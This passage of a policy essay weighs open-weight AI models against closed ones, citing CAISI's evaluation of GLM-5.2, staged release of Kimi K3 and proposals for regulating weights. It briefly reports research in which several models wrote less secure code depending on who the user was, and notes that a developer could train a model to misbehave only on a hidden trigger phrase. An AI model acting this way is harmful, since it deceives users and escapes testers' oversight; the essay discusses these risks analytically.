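The best argument for open weights is that, although they weaken trust through the developer, they offer something better. Anyone can test the model without asking permission, look inside it and publish the results. They can also keep the version they tested, whereas a company can change a closed model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or retire it. A user can confirm with a standard digital fingerprint that her copy is identical to the one the testers had. She could then rely on it even if the developer had gone bankrupt or lied about its own tests.

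An unchanging model also lets evidence build up. Suppose ten hospitals each test the same model on 30,000 realistic cases and none finds a dangerous answer. If the cases are independent and resemble real use, the 300,000 trials support a failure rate below about 1 in 100,000. With a closed model that changes every month, the hospitals could not be sure that last month's results still applied.

In its July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, CAISI reports that it downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it had set the model up properly. Z.ai had said that the model's coding ability fell between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

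The agency tested several things on which Z.ai had reported no results. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did. But none of the publicly known methods for hijacking an agent worked on it, and it seemed more robust than other open models. A business choosing a model could learn much more from these results than from Z.ai's stock market value.

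Testers have found less obvious faults too. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent research in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. A developer might not mention a fault like this, and fear of lawsuits might not bring it to light.

Inspection has limits, though. Researchers can see every number in a model and still not understand what most of them do. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, and testers might never try that phrase. CAISI also warns that tests of Z.ai's own online service might give different results, and it didn't test any version with the safeguards removed. Because the firm in the example was using an altered model, it couldn't rely on CAISI's report and would have had to test the altered version itself or go back to the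 original.

Open weights also help the people who choose a model much more than the people it is used against. A hospital can study a model before relying on it, but the target of a cyberattack doesn't choose the attacker's model, and knowing how dangerous it is won't stop the attack. Open models can help defenders, who can run them on their own computers without sending private data to another company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its own defence. But before a new model's weights are public, people need to find out whether it helps defenders more than attackers.

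The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return for the antitrust exemption they want, American AI companies publish capable open models on a regular schedule, each only after it has passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give users alternatives to Chinese models, but it wouldn't bind companies that didn't want the exemption, or any company in China. A law requiring a licence to publish weights would cover more companies, but it might conflict with the American right to free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech and advises lawmakers to include free speech protections anyway.

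Developers can also allow time for testing by releasing a model in stages. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, found that the model was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. Eleven days is a short time to examine a model that people may use for years. If the institutes had found something alarming, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, but neither government could have forced it to.
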